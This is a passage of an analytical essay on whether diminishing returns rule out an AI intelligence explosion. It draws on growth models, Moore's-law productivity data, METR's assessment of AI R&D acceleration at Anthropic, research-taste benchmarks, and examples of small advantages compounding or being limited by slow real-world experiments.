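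In the accelerating case, the formula gives infinite ability after 3.4 years, which is impossible. *the ai explosion might never happen* quotes an account that calls the accelerating case a "software singularity" and the other a "software fizzle", and accepts that returns would worsen long before infinity. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also allows for a case in between, where self-improvement only speeds up progress by some multiple.

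Even in the slow case, ability eventually passes any given level. Diminishing returns of this kind could therefore keep AI near the human level for a lifetime, but not permanently.

### What happened with computer chips

The standard evidence that progress gets harder comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

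That is a steep decline, but in the growth model it doesn't rule out accelerating progress. Over the roughly 43 years studied, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If *g* is 1, steady growth at these rates implies an *f* of about 0.8. The sum is then 1.8, well above the threshold. So if research effort had grown as fast as the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

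Whether AI could create such a link is uncertain. Twice as many transistors would have to produce twice as much useful research, and each generation of chips needs new factories, which take years to build. The number of transistors on a chip also isn't a measure of intelligence. But the study does establish that research can become much less productive per person without coming near the slow side of the threshold.

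### How fast AI research is going

The most direct evidence on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying research and development at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

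The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on an index combining many tests had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. The true uncertainty is larger. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

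METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. It tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks AI's share is less than half. He argues that once AI had made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra computing power caused much of the speed-up.

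Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under the formula, a 12-fold gain in labour with unchanged computing power makes progress about 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. The employees may be overestimating their gains, or the gains may be too recent to show up fully in the scores.

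Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, METR was not trying to confirm a prior belief, since its team had not expected substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent this year.

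A pace that doubles in about a year is hard to reconcile with returns that are already falling steeply. But it does not show that *f* + *g* is above 1, because money and computing power were growing too. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require *f* + *g* to stay above 1 the whole way, which is the point in dispute.

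### Why speed says little about the ceiling

Progress can be fast below a low ceiling and slow below a high one. Suppose ability grows exponentially when it is far below a ceiling *C* and slows as it gets close:

d*A*/d*t* = *rA*(1 − *A*/*C*),

where *r* is the growth rate with no ceiling. Let the human level be 1. If the ceiling is 10, a machine at the human level improves at 90 per cent of the unhindered rate. If the ceiling is 1,000, it improves at 99.9 per cent. METR's range runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no measurement of this kind could tell the two ceilings apart. The recent fast fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss has the same weakness as evidence. Fast progress does count against a ceiling just above today's models, since a machine at nine-tenths of the ceiling would have slowed to a tenth of the unhindered rate.

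In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI systems on what researchers call taste, here the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They measured how quickly the systems reached a given result and how good their final results were on eight AI research tasks, such as training a language model or making one resist hostile prompts. The system under test described an experiment but wrote no code. A second AI carried out the experiment on a single chip and reported the results, and the first system then chose the next experiment. This cycle could continue for up to 40 hours of chip time.

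Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and at least two attempted each task. The researchers used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and an AI needed 20, the AI would count as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37, and it cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

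The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts' and ignoring the chip time used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So AI was reaching expert results sooner and sooner, but its final results were improving no faster than before. This may be because the last gains on each task are much harder to get than the first, so reaching the expert's score sooner helps less in going beyond it.

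Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks on which the best achievable score was far above expert performance, so their results cannot show how common such tasks are.

They also gave every participant the problem to work on. *rTaste* (2026) points out this limitation, which matters because choosing the problem is a large part of research. In a less structured test, described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with thousands of dollars and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day and left more than half their budget for AI services unspent.

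Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But if people have to choose the problems and notice when a project is failing, research effort will not grow in proportion to AI's ability, and the growth model will overestimate how fast progress can be.

### When a small lead is worth a lot

The later premises in Branwen's reconstruction of the argument from hard problems are about rewards and their long-term effects, and can be summarized as the claim that small advantages have small effects. The argument concludes from these premises that neither an AI that becomes the best agent nor all AIs together will change the world much.

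Animal brains suggest that improvements can have large consequences even when returns diminish. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem 11 times as good at catching mice. People have 113 times as many neurons as cats. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, have remade much of the planet. Neuron count is a crude measure, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, and culture explains much of human power, but the example still shows a very large effect despite diminishing returns.

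The premise about rewards fails most clearly in contests where the winner takes the whole prize, such as patent races. A small advantage also becomes more reliable in a longer contest. Someone with a 55 per cent chance of winning each game will win a match of 101 games about 84 per cent of the time, and a match of 501 games about 99 per cent.

Thin profit margins can have a similar effect. Suppose a shipping company spends 97 pence of every pound it earns. If better planning software cuts its costs by 1 per cent, its profit rises from 3 pence to almost 4, an increase of about a third. The advantage lasts only until rivals buy the same software and cut their prices.

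Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it does so 90 per cent of the time. If a single mistake ruins the result, an improvement of less than one percentage point per step more than doubles the agent's success rate.

On other tasks, a small lead brings only a small reward. A factory that uses 1 per cent less steel by cutting waste saves about 1 per cent of its steel bill.

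Whether small rewards stay small depends on what an agent can do with them. A gain of 1 per cent per round, reinvested each time, multiplies an agent's resources by

1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145

after 500 rounds. Without reinvestment, the same gains add up to only a sixfold increase. If rivals learn from the agent, so that its gain shrinks by a hundredth of its size every round, the total increase is only about 2.7-fold even with reinvestment. The length of a round matters too. Five hundred days is about 16 months, but an agent that can reinvest only once a year would need five centuries.

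A simpler problem with generalizing from one AI to all of them is that many small effects can add up to a large one. Millions of drivers together affect the climate, for example, even though no single driver changes it noticeably. Branwen adds that developers could copy an AI of merely human ability onto as many computers as they had, and that a million extra scientists would matter even if none was exceptional, as long as they did different work.

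### Betting on events

Traders with a small advantage in forecasting can make money on prediction markets, and some AI systems now do. They can bet each day's winnings the next day, so this looks like a good example of a small advantage that compounds.

The profitable traders we hear about are a selected group, though, since people seldom publicise systems that lost money. If 1,000 trading programs with no skill each made 100 bets at even odds, the luckiest would probably win about 66 bets, for a profit of 32 per cent on the money it staked. Anyone who heard only about that program would think it was very skilled. A fair test would choose the programs first and then count all their later bets, including those of programs that went bankrupt.

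Even a real edge would eventually stop compounding. A large bet moves the price against the buyer, so a strategy that works with a thousand dollars may fail with a million. Each trader's profit is also another trader's loss, so AI systems that trade mostly with one another cannot all profit. The premise about all AIs together is partly right here, because the total profit can stay small however many capable systems join the market. Society may still gain if their trading makes prices more accurate.

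### Work that thinking cannot speed up

The best reply in defense of diminishing returns is that progress depends on more than thought. Amodei lists the slowness of the outside world, the need for data, and the intrinsic complexity of some systems among the limits on what intelligence can achieve. If a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials, an AI that thinks a million times as fast still needs eight years for the trials, so it finishes the project only 1.25 times as fast.

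In AI research, the disagreement is about how far thinking can replace experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, it always can to some extent. With the same computing power, doubling the labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and a thousandfold increase makes it about 45 times as fast. The results are different if experiments take up 45 per cent of a project's time and nothing can shorten them. Doubling the speed of everything else then makes the project 1.4 times as fast, close to the formula's figure, but a thousandfold increase makes it only 2.2 times as fast. The two models imply very different futures, but the modest speed-ups so far provide little evidence about which is right.

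METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The results on research taste suggest that thinking can replace some experiments, because an AI that is 2.3 times as efficient reaches the expert's score in 43 per cent of the chip time.

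Choosing better experiments can speed up progress even when each experiment takes years. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials are approved. If an AI could pick candidates well enough to raise that to one in two, testing the same number of drugs would yield five times as many approvals, even though each drug would take just as long to test.
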